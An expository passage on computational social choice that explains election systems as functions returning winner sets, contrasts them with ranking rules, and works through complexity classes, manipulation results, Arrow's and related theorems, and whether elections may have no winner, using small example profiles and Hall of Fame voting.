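# Election systems as maps to sets of winners, and how they differ from rules that output a ranking

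## Elections, voting rules and the complexity terms needed

In computational social choice, which applies computer science to the theory of voting and other collective decisions, an election system is a function that maps each election to a set of winners. Each election, written (C, V), has two parts: the candidates, who form a finite set C, and the votes cast on them, which make up a finite collection V. The winner set W can be any subset of C, so it may contain one candidate, several tied candidates, every candidate, or none. Many authors call the same function a "voting rule" or "voting system".

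An election system outputs a set of winners, whereas a ranking rule outputs a ranking of all the candidates, with ties allowed. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006) draw this distinction in their survey *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, writing that election systems "focus completely on separating the candidates into winners and nonwinners". They call a ranking rule a "social choice function", but other authors use that term for other things, so "ranking rule" is safer. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues, in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, the opening chapter of the field's handbook, call a ranking rule a social welfare function. It takes one tie-free ranking from each voter and returns a single ranking in which candidates may tie.

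Suppose three candidates finish a points count with 9, 6 and 6. An election system outputs only the set of winners, which here contains just the first candidate. A ranking rule also shows that the other two are tied behind the leader. The set of winners is enough for a committee hiring one person, but a search engine that merges several lists of results needs a ranking.

The winner-set definition is still in use. *The Cost of Failure* (Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne, 2026) defines a voting rule as a function from an election to a possibly empty subset of C. Economists often exclude the empty set by definition in pure social choice papers, as *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* (2012) points out.

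### Candidates and votes

A vote is usually either a strict ranking or an approval vector, and *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2025) uses both. A strict ranking, the more common form, orders every candidate without ties, as in b > c > a. An approval vector is a string with one bit per candidate, 1 if the voter approves of the candidate and 0 if not.

V is a collection rather than a set, because two people may cast identical votes and both must count. Most papers drop the voters' names. *Search versus Decision* keeps them because an election system could in principle use them, even if the familiar ones don't. The definition also allows elections with no candidates or no voters, which Faliszewski and colleagues accept as legal "though a bit bizarre". These cases come up in proofs. With no votes, every candidate has zero points, so a rule that elects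 whoever has the most points elects everybody.

Votes often rank more candidates than are running. Someone may withdraw, or a first round may eliminate half the field. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) gives the usual convention for this case. If the votes in V rank the candidates in C and the election is over a smaller set C′, the candidates outside C′ are deleted from each vote and the rest stay in the same order. The vote a > b > c becomes a > b when c is removed. An approval vector loses the bits for the deleted candidates. The convention assumes that removing c does not change how any voter ranks a and b.

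### Five voting rules and two small elections

Three of the simple rules are scoring rules. Such a rule fixes a list of points, one number for each position in a ranking and never increasing from top to bottom; each candidate collects points from every vote, and the candidates with the highest total win. For m candidates:

- Plurality gives one point for a first place and nothing otherwise: (1, 0, …, 0).
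- Veto gives one point for every place except the last, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate: (1, …, 1, 0).
- Borda gives a candidate one point for each candidate ranked below: (m−1, m−2, …, 0).

Approval voting counts the 1s in the approval vectors and elects every candidate with the largest count. In Condorcet voting, a candidate wins exactly when, for every other candidate, more than half of the voters prefer the winner to that candidate. There can be at most one such candidate, called a Condorcet winner, because two would each have to beat the other.

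Published definitions of the same rule sometimes differ without changing the winners. In the early complexity papers, Borda points run from m down to 1 rather than from m − 1 down to 0, so every candidate gets one extra point per vote.

Two small elections over the candidates a, b and c show how much the results of these rules can differ. Profile A has seven votes: three are a > b > c, two are b > c > a, and two are c > b > a. Profile B has three votes: a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b.

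| Rule | Profile A: points for a, b, c | Winner set | Profile B: points for a, b, c | Winner set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3, 2, 2 | {a} | 1, 1, 1 | {a, b, c} |
| Veto | 3, 7, 4 | {b} | 2, 2, 2 | {a, b, c} |
| Borda | 6, 9, 6 | {b} | 3, 3, 3 | {a, b, c} |
| Condorcet | no points | {b} | no points | ∅ |

In Profile A, plurality elects a, which has three of the seven first places. The other four voters all rank a last. Head to head, b beats a by 4 to 3 and beats c by 5 to 2, so b is the Condorcet winner. If c is removed and the votes are restricted to a and b, plurality elects b by 4 to 3.

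In Profile B, majorities of 2 to 1 prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. This cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, gives Condorcet voting an empty winner set, whereas under the three scoring rules all the candidates tie and are elected. The same election thus produces both extremes that the condition ∅ ⊆ W ⊆ C permits. The cycle also explains why Brandt and colleagues deny that pairwise majority comparison is a social welfare function, since a cycle is not a ranking, even with ties allowed.

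Approval voting is missing from the table because a ranking does not show which candidates a voter approves of. If all seven voters in Profile A approve of their top two, the counts match the veto row and b wins. If the three supporters of a approve of a alone and the other four voters still approve of their top two, the counts are 3, 4 and 4, and the winner set is {b, c}.

### The complexity classes

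All five rules require little computation. Plurality requires one pass through the ballots, and Condorcet voting requires checking each ballot once for each pair of candidates. Some other rules require far more computation, and describing how much more takes some terms from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, with infinitely many possible inputs. An example is "Given C, V and a candidate p, is p in the winner set?" An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. **P** is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and theorists treat membership in P as the formal version of "feasible". Exponential functions soon become much larger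 than polynomials. When n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number.

**NP** is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. (NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial".) *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given a list of 300 names, a computer can quickly check all 44,850 pairs. But for the general problem of finding such a group, where the network and the size of the group are both part of the input, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups.

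**coNP** contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. "Is there no group of 300 mutual friends?" belongs to coNP because one such group proves the answer is no. A "yes" answer has no obvious short proof.

Every problem in P is also in NP and in coNP, since an algorithm that can find the answer without the evidence can ignore it. Whether P equals NP was still open when Fortnow wrote in December 2026, though most theorists expect them to differ. Every claim that an NP-complete problem is intractable depends on that expectation, so carefully stated theorems include the condition "unless P = NP".

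Hardness results compare problems through reductions. In the standard definition, given by Bui and colleagues, a problem A reduces to a problem B if there is a polynomial-time computable function f such that, for every input x, the answer to A on x is yes if and only if the answer to B on f(x) is yes. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, which computes f(x) and solves B on the result. It follows that if A is hard, so is B. To prove a voting problem hard, one therefore reduces a known hard problem to it, not the reverse.

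A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and **NP-complete** if it is also in NP. The friends problem is NP-complete. An NP-hard problem may lie well outside NP, and some winner problems probably do.

Classifying those problems requires one more class, **Θ₂ᵖ**, which is defined using an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from a fixed problem in a single step. Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an oracle for an NP problem, provided that it submits all its questions before receiving any answers. Theorists call this parallel access to NP.

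Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, in *Dodgson's Rule and Young's Rule*, illustrate the class by asking whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has an odd number of members. Finding a group of 101 does not settle the question, since a group of 102 might exist. An NP oracle makes the question easy. For a network of n people, one can ask it all at once whether there is a group of size at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to n. The largest number that gets a yes is the size of the largest group.

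The same example suggests an equivalent definition. An algorithm that can wait for each answer before asking the next question can find the last yes by repeated halving, so for 1,000 people it needs about 10 questions instead of 1,000. Theorists have proved that, in general, algorithms that ask a polynomial number of questions in one batch can solve the same problems as algorithms that ask a logarithmic number one after another.

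The classes fit together as follows:

P ⊆ NP ∪ coNP ⊆ Θ₂ᵖ ⊆ Pᴺᴾ ⊆ NPᴺᴾ ∩ coNPᴺᴾ

One oracle question is enough to show the second inclusion. The algorithm returns the oracle's answer for a problem in NP and reverses it for a problem in coNP. Pᴺᴾ removes the requirement that all questions be asked in a single batch, so later questions may depend on earlier answers. NPᴺᴾ and coNPᴺᴾ are the versions of NP and coNP in which the algorithm that checks the evidence can also use an NP oracle. Brandt and colleagues report that theorists strongly believe the classes in this hierarchy are all different, but that no two neighbouring classes have been proved different.

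### How elections became a subject for complexity theory

By the 1980s, economists knew from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and related results that, under every reasonable election system, some voter will sometimes gain by voting insincerely. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how much computation that voter would need to find a beneficial insincere vote. They defined a voting scheme as an algorithm that outputs a subset of the candidate set C, so complexity research on elections has used the winner-set definition from the start.

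Under many familiar rules, including plurality and Borda, a manipulator can easily find a ballot that makes a favoured candidate win, if one exists. The manipulator ranks the favourite first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining candidate who can be ranked there without stopping the favourite from winning. If no remaining candidate can fill the next place, no ballot would make the favourite win.

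Second-order Copeland, versions of which chess federations were already using to break ties, is an exception. A candidate's first score is the number of head-to-head wins minus the number of losses. Among those who tie for the lead, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Moving a candidate up the ballot can therefore help a rival who has beaten that candidate, so filling the places one at a time no longer works. Bartholdi and colleagues proved the manipulation problem NP-complete by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list can hold at once, where each clause joins three true-or-false conditions with "or".

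The reduction first builds a tournament, then turns it into votes. Each clause becomes a player, and each variable becomes a pair of players, "true" and "false", who have yet to play each other. Each clause player has beaten the three players that stand for its conditions, and ties with the favourite c only if all three win their remaining matches. A loss by one of these three means that its condition holds. A clause player therefore falls short of c exactly when at least one of its conditions holds, so c can finish alone in first place if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

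Hardness was an advantage in that case, but the same three researchers also found one where it was a disadvantage. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed electing whichever candidate needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. In Profile B each candidate needs one swap, so all three win. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, proved that deciding whether a given candidate has won under this rule is NP-hard. Bartholdi's web page on the work, Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice*, describes the "delicious paradox" that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could establish that the candidate had won. In 1997 Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe showed that the problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ. According to Caragiannis and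 colleagues, the only complete problems known for this class until then were artificial or purely mathematical.

Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulation is NP-complete for single transferable vote, which eliminates weak candidates round by round and is used in some countries. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010), in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, count this among the founding results of the research programme. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick studied control, where the person running the election changes its structure by adding, removing or partitioning candidates or voters. NP-hardness offers limited protection against such attacks because it concerns the worst inputs, and an attacker may face easy ones.

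Brandt and colleagues also credit a group around Bernard Monjardet and Olivier Hudry, which began studying the complexity of aggregating preferences at about the same time as these papers. The name "computational social choice" came later, with the announcement of a workshop in Amsterdam in 2006.

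## Choosing what the rule outputs: one winner, a set of winners or a ranking

Many complexity papers define a voting rule as returning a set of winners. An economist or logician studying what looks like the same rule may define it as returning one candidate, a ranking or several rankings. The ballots and the arithmetic can be identical in every case, but the type of output determines which impossibility theorems apply.

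### The output types and their names

L(C) denotes the set of strict rankings of C, R(C) the set of all rankings of C, with or without ties, and 𝒫(C) the set of all subsets of C, including ∅ and C. If n voters each submit a strict ranking, their votes form an element of L(C)ⁿ, called a profile.

The term "social choice function" causes the most confusion. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, use it for a function that returns a nonempty set of candidates, as does Grossi (2021) in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues note that some authors reserve the term for functions with exactly one winner and call the version that allows ties a "social choice correspondence". Faliszewski and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, use it for a rule that outputs a ranking. In *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and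 Social Choice Theory*, Kalai and Mossel (2017) use it for a function that turns a profile into a choice function c, which picks one candidate c(S) from every nonempty subset S of C, where S is the set of available candidates. They add that other authors use the term for a function that returns a single winner.

"Voting rule" also has more than one meaning. Dey's doctoral thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2016), uses it for a function that returns one candidate and uses "voting correspondence" for one that returns a nonempty set. Adding a tie-breaking rule to a voting correspondence produces a voting rule. In the handbook of Brandt and colleagues, the meaning changes from chapter to chapter. William Zwicker's chapter on voting theory uses "voting rule" as a generic term for rules with any kind of ballot and output, while the chapter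 on control and bribery uses it for functions whose winner set may be empty.

Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny defined in 1959, returns a set of rankings because rankings can tie. For each strict ranking, the rule counts the pairs of candidates that each vote puts in the opposite order, then adds up the counts across all votes. It returns every ranking with the lowest total. In Profile A, that is only b > c > a. In Profile B, the three rankings that the voters submitted have a total of 4 each and the other three have 5, so the rule returns all three submitted rankings.

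| Output | Signature | Names in use | Possible outputs for 3 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | L(C)ⁿ → C | Brandt and colleagues: resolute social choice function; Dey: voting rule | 3 |
| A nonempty set of candidates | L(C)ⁿ → 𝒫(C) ∖ {∅} | Brandt and colleagues and Grossi: social choice function; Dey: voting correspondence; others: social choice correspondence | 7 |
| Any set of candidates | L(C)ⁿ → 𝒫(C) | Faliszewski and colleagues: election system; Chavrimootoo and Jeansonne: voting rule | 8 |
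| A strict ranking | L(C)ⁿ → L(C) | usually no name of its own; a social welfare function that never ties | 6 |
| A tied ranking | L(C)ⁿ → R(C) | Brandt and colleagues: social welfare function; Grossi: social preference function; Faliszewski and colleagues: social choice function | 13 |
| A nonempty set of strict rankings | L(C)ⁿ → 𝒫(L(C)) ∖ {∅} | Brandt and colleagues: social preference function | 63 |
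| A choice from every nonempty subset | L(C)ⁿ → choice functions on C | Kalai and Mossel: social choice function | 24 |

So "social preference function" also has two meanings. Grossi acknowledges that a function that returns a single ranking, with ties allowed, is more commonly called a "social welfare function".

These signatures hold C and n fixed, as social choice theorists often do, but a complexity result can't fix both. With m candidates and n voters there are only (m!)ⁿ profiles, so if both numbers were fixed, a program could store every answer in a table and look it up in constant time, and no problem would be hard. In complexity theory, an election system is therefore a single function defined on all pairs (C, V), and its definition has to cover every number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues, for instance, write plurality as a family of point lists, one for each number of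 candidates: the empty list, (1), (1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and so on.

### How to find out which meaning a paper uses

The name of the function is weak evidence, so it is better to check the following, roughly in this order.

1. Find the formal definition, usually under "Preliminaries", and read what stands to the right of the arrow, or after "outputs" or "returns".
2. If the output is a set, look for "nonempty" or "∖ {∅}". If neither appears, see what the paper does with Condorcet voting when there is no Condorcet winner. Some authors return ∅. Zwicker's chapter instead leaves the function undefined on such profiles, which makes it a function on a smaller domain.
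3. See how the paper writes that p wins. "f(V) = p" suggests a single winner and "p ∈ f(V)" a set. Notation alone doesn't settle the matter, because some authors write f(V) = p as shorthand for f(V) = {p}.
4. Work out what plurality returns on Profile B under the paper's definition. The answer might be a (with a tie-breaking rule), {a, b, c}, or a ranking with all three level.
5. Check whether the function also takes a set of available candidates, as in Kalai and Mossel's definition.

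Someone who then cites the paper should repeat its definition along with its term.

### Counting the outputs

Most of the counts in the table are short calculations. The 13 tied rankings of three candidates consist of one with everybody level, six with two levels (a leader above a tied pair, or a tied pair above a loser, in three ways each), and the six strict rankings. For m candidates, let T(m) be the number of tied rankings, with T(0) = 1. Choosing k candidates for the top level and then ranking the rest gives

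T(m) = Σ (m choose k) · T(m − k), summed over k = 1, …, m.

For m = 1 to 5 candidates, the number of rankings with ties allowed is 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541. With five candidates, there are 5 possible single winners, 32 subsets, 120 strict rankings and 541 rankings that allow ties.

A single ranking is short to write down, however many rankings are possible, but a set of rankings can be very long. Suppose two voters submit exactly opposite rankings. Any ranking then agrees with exactly one of them on each pair of candidates, so all rankings have the same total and Kemeny's rule returns every one of them. With ten candidates, that is 3,628,800 rankings. No polynomial-time algorithm can write out a list that grows like m!, so complexity questions about Kemeny's rule have to be about a smaller output, such as one best ranking, or whether a given candidate is ranked first in any of them.

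The 24 choice functions come from three options for the full set of candidates and two for each of the three pairs, which gives 3 × 2³. Only six of them match a ranking, meaning that c(S) is always the highest-ranked member of S. Plurality on Profile A produces one of the other 18. It picks a from all three candidates, b from {a, b}, c from {a, c} and b from {b, c}, and no ranking can put a first if a loses to both of the others. Kalai and Mossel cite a theorem of Donald Saari that plurality, given enough voters, can produce every choice function. We therefore can't infer whom plurality would pick from one set of candidates from its choices on other sets. Kalai and Mossel extend the theorem to a broader class of rules that, like plurality, use only each voter's favourite among the available candidates.

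### Why a winner set is not just a ranking with two levels

An election system can almost be treated as a rule that ranks the winners on the top level and everyone else below, except that the empty set and the set C of all candidates give the same ranking. In both cases all candidates are level, because either nobody is on top or nobody is below. For m ≥ 1 candidates, each of the other 2ᵐ − 2 subsets of C gives a different ranking with exactly two levels. The 2ᵐ winner sets therefore correspond to only 2ᵐ − 1 rankings. For three candidates, there are eight winner sets and seven rankings.

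In the earlier table, Profile B gives C, the set of all three candidates, under plurality and ∅ under Condorcet voting. A hiring committee with the first result has three acceptable people and needs to pick one, while a committee with the second has no one to appoint. The two results are identical as rankings because all three candidates are tied in both.

Nonempty winner sets are, at least formally, a special case of tied rankings, because each of the 2ᵐ − 1 nonempty sets of m candidates matches exactly one ranking with at most two levels. We can therefore translate a rule that always returns a nonempty set into one that returns a ranking, and back, without losing anything. We can't do this for a rule that may also return ∅. Even when the translation is exact, using it to apply a theorem about rankings to winner sets may achieve very little, as Arrow's theorem shows.

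### Arrow's theorem is about rankings

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem concerns functions from L(C)ⁿ to R(C). Such a function is weakly Paretian if the output ranks x strictly above y whenever every voter ranks x above y. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of x and y in the output depends only on how each voter orders x and y. It is a dictatorship if, for some fixed voter, the output ranks x above y whenever that voter does. As Brandt and colleagues state the theorem, if there are at least three candidates and finitely many voters, every weakly Paretian function that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives is a dictatorship.

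Plurality, read as a ranking by number of first places, violates independence. In Profile A, it ranks a above b by 3 first places to 2. If the two voters with c > b > a switch to b > c > a, b leads a by 4 to 3, even though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

The proof shows why the output has to be a ranking. Call a group of voters decisive if, for every pair x and y, the output ranks x above y whenever all members of the group do. By the Pareto condition, the set of all voters is decisive. Now take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two parts, G and H. Let G vote a > b > c, let H vote b > c > a, and let everyone else vote c > a > b, which is the pattern of Profile B. The members of G and H all rank b above c, so the output does too. There are two cases:

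- The output ranks a above c. Only G ranks a above c, and everyone else disagrees. By independence, G then prevails on this pair whenever the voters split in this way, and a short lemma extends this to every pair, so G is decisive.
- The output ranks c level with a or higher. Since b is above c, b must be above a. Only H ranks b above a, so by the same reasoning H is decisive.

Either way a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the step leaves a group of one, the dictator. The second case depends on transitivity, which is a property of rankings. A winner set doesn't show how the losers compare with one another, so the argument can't be applied to it.

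Grossi proves that, with three or more candidates, the two conditions force a strict ranking even when the rule is allowed to output ties, so allowing ties does not avoid the problem. With three candidates, for example, there are 13 possible rankings, and only the six without ties could appear.

Arrow's theorem is true but uninformative when applied to winner sets treated as two-level rankings, so it does not prove, as writers sometimes claim, that there is no fair way to choose a winner. If everyone votes a > b > c, the Pareto condition requires three levels, so no rule with a two-level output can satisfy it, not even a dictator's choice of a winner. This failure comes from the number of levels and has no bearing on fairness. The sensible Pareto condition for winner sets is that x does not win if every voter prefers y to x. Plurality and Borda both satisfy it. Grossi's notes use "Pareto"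 for both conditions, as is common, which makes them easy to confuse.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about single winners

A function from L(C)ⁿ to C is nonimposed if every candidate wins under some profile. It is strategyproof if no voter, by changing only their own ballot, can ever replace the winner with someone they sincerely prefer. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that, with at least three candidates, every nonimposed and strategyproof function is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter's top choice always wins.

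The definition of "strategyproof" compares one winner with another on a voter's ballot, but a ballot doesn't rank sets of candidates. For example, if one of the two voters with c > b > a in Profile A switches to b > c > a under plurality, the winner set changes from {a} to {a, b}. The voter's original ballot puts b above a, but it doesn't show whether the voter prefers {a, b} to {a}.

One way around this is to count only cases where one sole winner replaces another, which is how Zwicker first defines manipulation by a single voter. Under that definition, nobody can manipulate plurality. A voter who prefers y to the sole winner x has not put x first, so changing the ballot cannot lower x's count. The voter can give y one more first place, but this at best produces a tie. Plurality is also not a dictatorship, and every candidate can win alone, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is false when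 quoted for winner sets with this definition.

The theorem does apply once a tie-breaking rule has reduced every winner set to one candidate. Suppose ties go to the candidate who comes last in the alphabet. The voter's switch in Profile A then elects b alone, which the voter prefers to a. But Brandt and colleagues point out that the voter's gain might be due to the tie-breaking rule and not the original rule. This limitation is serious because many natural rules cannot avoid ties. Profile B is symmetric, so a rule that treats all voters and all candidates alike cannot single out one of the three.

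### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem is about nonempty sets

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz dealt with ties directly in a theorem published in 2000. Their functions map L(C)ⁿ to 𝒫(C) ∖ {∅}, and Duggan and Schwartz assume that someone will eventually pick one candidate from the winner set. An optimistic voter judges a winner set by its best member, according to the voter's own ranking, and a pessimistic voter judges it by its worst. A function is manipulable by optimists if, under some profile, some voter can improve the best member by changing their ballot, and manipulable by pessimists if some voter can improve the worst member in this way. "Nonimposed" now means that every candidate is the sole winner under some profile.

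By the theorem, if there are at least three candidates, any nonimposed function that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate has a nominator, a voter whose top choice is always among the winners. A nominator is weaker than a dictator because other candidates may win too.

Plurality now fails in the expected way. In Profile A, the voter who changes the outcome from {a} to {a, b} gains if they are an optimist, because they prefer b to a, but not if they are a pessimist, because the worst winner is still a.

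Some rules pass both tests. One is the omninominator rule, which elects every candidate who has at least one first place. An optimist cannot improve the result, because their favourite already wins. A pessimist cannot remove the candidates whom other voters put first, and can only move their own first-place vote from their favourite to somebody worse. However, the rule produces many ties. In a mayoral election, everyone with at least one first-place vote would tie for mayor. Brandt and colleagues derive from the theorem that any nonimposed rule that treats all voters alike and resists both optimists and pessimists must always elect every candidate the omninominator rule elects. In Profile A, that means all three candidates.

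This is therefore the theorem to cite for a rule that returns nonempty sets. It doesn't cover every election system, because the empty set has no best or worst member. Faliszewski and colleagues cite both manipulation theorems for the claim that "every reasonable election system can be manipulated", although their own definition allows ∅. The claim is fine as motivation for studying complexity, but taken literally it holds only if "reasonable" excludes Condorcet voting, which they later define as an election system.

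Neither theorem covers Condorcet voting, and whether voters can manipulate it depends on a decision that neither theorem addresses. Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and some voter prefers y. That voter already ranks y above x, so changing the ballot cannot add to y's support against x or make y the Condorcet winner. Zwicker's chapter includes a theorem by Campbell and Kelly that builds on this. It says that electing the Condorcet winner is the only strategyproof way to choose a single winner that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, provided that there are three or more candidates, the number of voters is odd, and only profiles with a Condorcet winner are allowed.

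That leaves changes between one winner and none. In Profile B, the voter with a > b > c can make b the Condorcet winner by switching to b > a > c. The voter gains if they prefer b to no winner. If voters cannot compare "no winner" with any candidate, no single voter can manipulate Condorcet voting. So to determine whether voters can manipulate a rule that can return ∅, we have to specify where ∅ stands in their preferences.

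### A property that depends on the output type

Changing what a rule outputs can also make incompatible properties compatible. A rule is reinforcing if, whenever two separate groups of voters hold their own elections and the results have something in common, a joint election returns exactly what they have in common. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner alone whenever there is one. Brandt and colleagues report that no rule that returns nonempty sets of candidates has both properties.

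For rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, nine voters are enough to show that reinforcement conflicts with Condorcet consistency. Suppose six of them vote as in two copies of Profile B, and the other three vote b > a > c, b > a > c and a > b > c. By symmetry, the result among the six must be {a, b, c}. Among the three, b is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects b alone. Since only b is in both results, a reinforcing rule must elect b alone in the joint election. But among all nine voters, a beats both b and c by 5 to 4, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must elect a alone.

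If the empty set is a permitted output, the contradiction disappears. Condorcet voting returns ∅ for the six voters, which shares no candidate with {b}, so reinforcement imposes no requirement on the joint election. Condorcet voting is reinforcing in general, since a candidate with a majority over every rival in both groups also has one in the two groups combined. Allowing this one extra output, the eighth subset when there are three candidates, therefore makes Condorcet voting a counterexample to the theorem.

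A rule can also avoid this problem by returning a set of rankings. For the six voters, Kemeny's rule returns the three rankings of Profile B, and for the other three it returns b > a > c. No ranking appears in both results, so the rule can return a > b > c for all nine, with the Condorcet winner on top, without violating reinforcement. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that, among functions that return sets of rankings, only Kemeny's rule is reinforcing, Condorcet-consistent and neutral between candidates. Brandt and colleagues caution that reinforcement is a much weaker requirement for rankings than for winners. Kemeny's rule is no longer reinforcing if we keep only the top candidate of each ranking. The six voters then elect {a, b, c}, the three elect {b}, and all nine elect {a}.

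## Deciding whether an election may have no winner

Condorcet voting is exempt from the theorem on reinforcement only because it may return ∅, the empty set of winners. Anyone who defines a voting rule therefore has to decide whether to allow ∅ as a result. Traditional social choice theorists exclude it, while many authors in computational social choice allow it.

### The case for always electing someone

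Theorists of choice usually write the requirement of at least one winner into their definitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a choice function takes any set B of options and returns a subset of B, which may be empty only if B is empty. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, start from the same definition and call it arguably the most basic model of individual and collective choice.

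Requiring at least one winner makes sense given what the function models. The encyclopedia describes the chosen options as those that a deliberating agent "has not ruled out for choice". The agent will act on one of them, so an agent who has ruled out everything hasn't finished deliberating. Similarly, a town that needs a mayor hasn't finished choosing one if it has ruled out every candidate.

An agent can still decide to do nothing, but then "nothing" is one of the options. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a polite dinner guest has two options, taking the last apple in the fruit basket or taking nothing. A hiring committee that might appoint nobody could likewise put "no appointment" on the ballot. Unlike allowing ∅ as an outcome, this records how voters rank "no appointment" against the candidates. Whether voters can manipulate Condorcet voting depends on that ranking.

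Majority cycles are harder to handle this way, because no voter asked for an empty result. The encyclopedia gives two standard ways to derive choices from a preference relation: choose the options that are at least as good as all the others, or choose those to which no other option is preferred. When preferences form a cycle, both methods return ∅, so neither is a choice function. In 1972, Thomas Schwartz proposed a third method, which ignores preferences that are part of a cycle. It chooses a, b and c from the majority preferences of Profile B.

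### The case for allowing nobody to win

Researchers in computational social choice often appeal to symmetry to justify allowing an election to have no winner. Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections*, find it "ugly and asymmetric" to forbid an empty winner set while allowing every candidate to win. This is a matter of taste, and it wouldn't persuade a town that needs a mayor to accept an election without a winner.

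Condorcet voting provides a better reason to allow ∅. If ∅ is not allowed, an author can leave the rule undefined on Profile B, as Zwicker does, but a decision problem needs an answer for every input. Electing all three candidates instead gives a different rule, under which a candidate can win by being part of a cycle. Allowing ∅ keeps the rule as most people would describe it and defines it for every profile.

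Some real elections also set a threshold that nobody may reach. Fitzsimmons and colleagues and *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems* both use the example of the National Baseball Hall of Fame. Each voting member of the Baseball Writers' Association of America names up to ten players, and the winner set is

W = {c ∈ C : at least 75 percent of the ballots name c}.

In the 2021 vote the writers cast 401 ballots, so a player needed 301 votes. According to the National Baseball Hall of Fame's *2021 BBWAA voting results yield no electees* (2021), the pitcher Curt Schilling came first with 285, or 71.1 percent, and nobody was elected. Approval voting would have elected Schilling on the same ballots. Blank ballots never affect the result of approval voting, but they raise the threshold in the Hall of Fame vote. Without the 14 blank ballots submitted that year, a player would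 have needed 291 votes, still more than Schilling received.

The Hall of Fame vote is a good example of an election that can sensibly have no winner, but a poor example of symmetry between everyone losing and everyone winning. Each voter can name at most ten players, so at most 13 players can reach the three quarters of ballots needed for election. The 2021 ballot listed 25 players, so they could not all have won.

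The papers also undercount how often this has happened. *Search versus Decision*, from 2012, lists 1945, 1950 and 1960, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues put the total at four, including 2013. The National Baseball Hall of Fame lists nine years: 1945, 1946, 1950, 1958, 1960, 1971, 1996, 2013 and 2021. The correct total was therefore seven when the first paper appeared and eight when the second did. A news report on the 2021 vote, *No new Hall electees in rare outcome* (2021), also lists nine years but has 1965 in place of 1946, although the Hall's record shows no writers' election in 1965. The list has not grown since 2021. The Hall's *Carlos Beltrán, Andruw Jones Elected to Hall of Fame by BBWAA* (2026) reports that the 75 percent rule still applied in January 2026 and that two players met it.

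Smaller committees also elect members to the Hall, so it can gain members in a year when the writers elect no one. Among years in which the writers voted, the news report lists only 1950, 1958, 1960 and 2021 as years with no new member by any route.

Fitzsimmons and colleagues attribute the empty results to weak fields of candidates. That doesn't fit 1960, when the writers may have split their votes because so many players were qualified, according to the National Baseball Hall of Fame's *39 future Hall of Famers on BBWAA ballot*. It doesn't fit 2013 either, since the writers later elected six players from that year's ballot and committees elected three more. Under a threshold rule, an empty winner set shows that the voters did not agree on anyone, which can happen even when the candidates are strong.

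### Elections without candidates

Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2022), in *Search versus Search for Collapsing Electoral Control Types*, argue that the standard definitions require allowing elections with no winner. They consider run-off partition, an attack in which the person running the election splits the candidates into two groups, holds a first-round election in each, and sends the survivors to a final. If p is the only candidate, the only possible split is into {p} and ∅. The second group holds an election without candidates, so its winner set must be ∅. If elections with no winners were illegal, the attack would be undefined whenever only one candidate runs.

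The argument is correct, but it shows only that an election with no candidates must have no winners. An author can still require a winner whenever there is at least one candidate, as Fitzsimmons and colleagues do for the systems they construct. Forbidding empty groups would be a worse fix, because a lone candidate p could then not be placed in any legal split. The answer to "Is there a split that makes p win?" would be no, even though p is unopposed.

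A round can also have no candidates even when many entered the election. In one common version of the attack, a candidate must be the only winner of the first round to reach the final. Suppose the organiser of Profile B puts all three candidates in one group and uses plurality. They tie, so the final has no candidates. A two-stage election that uses plurality in both rounds can therefore end with no winner, even though plurality always elects someone when there is at least one candidate.

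### What happens to the weak axiom of revealed preference

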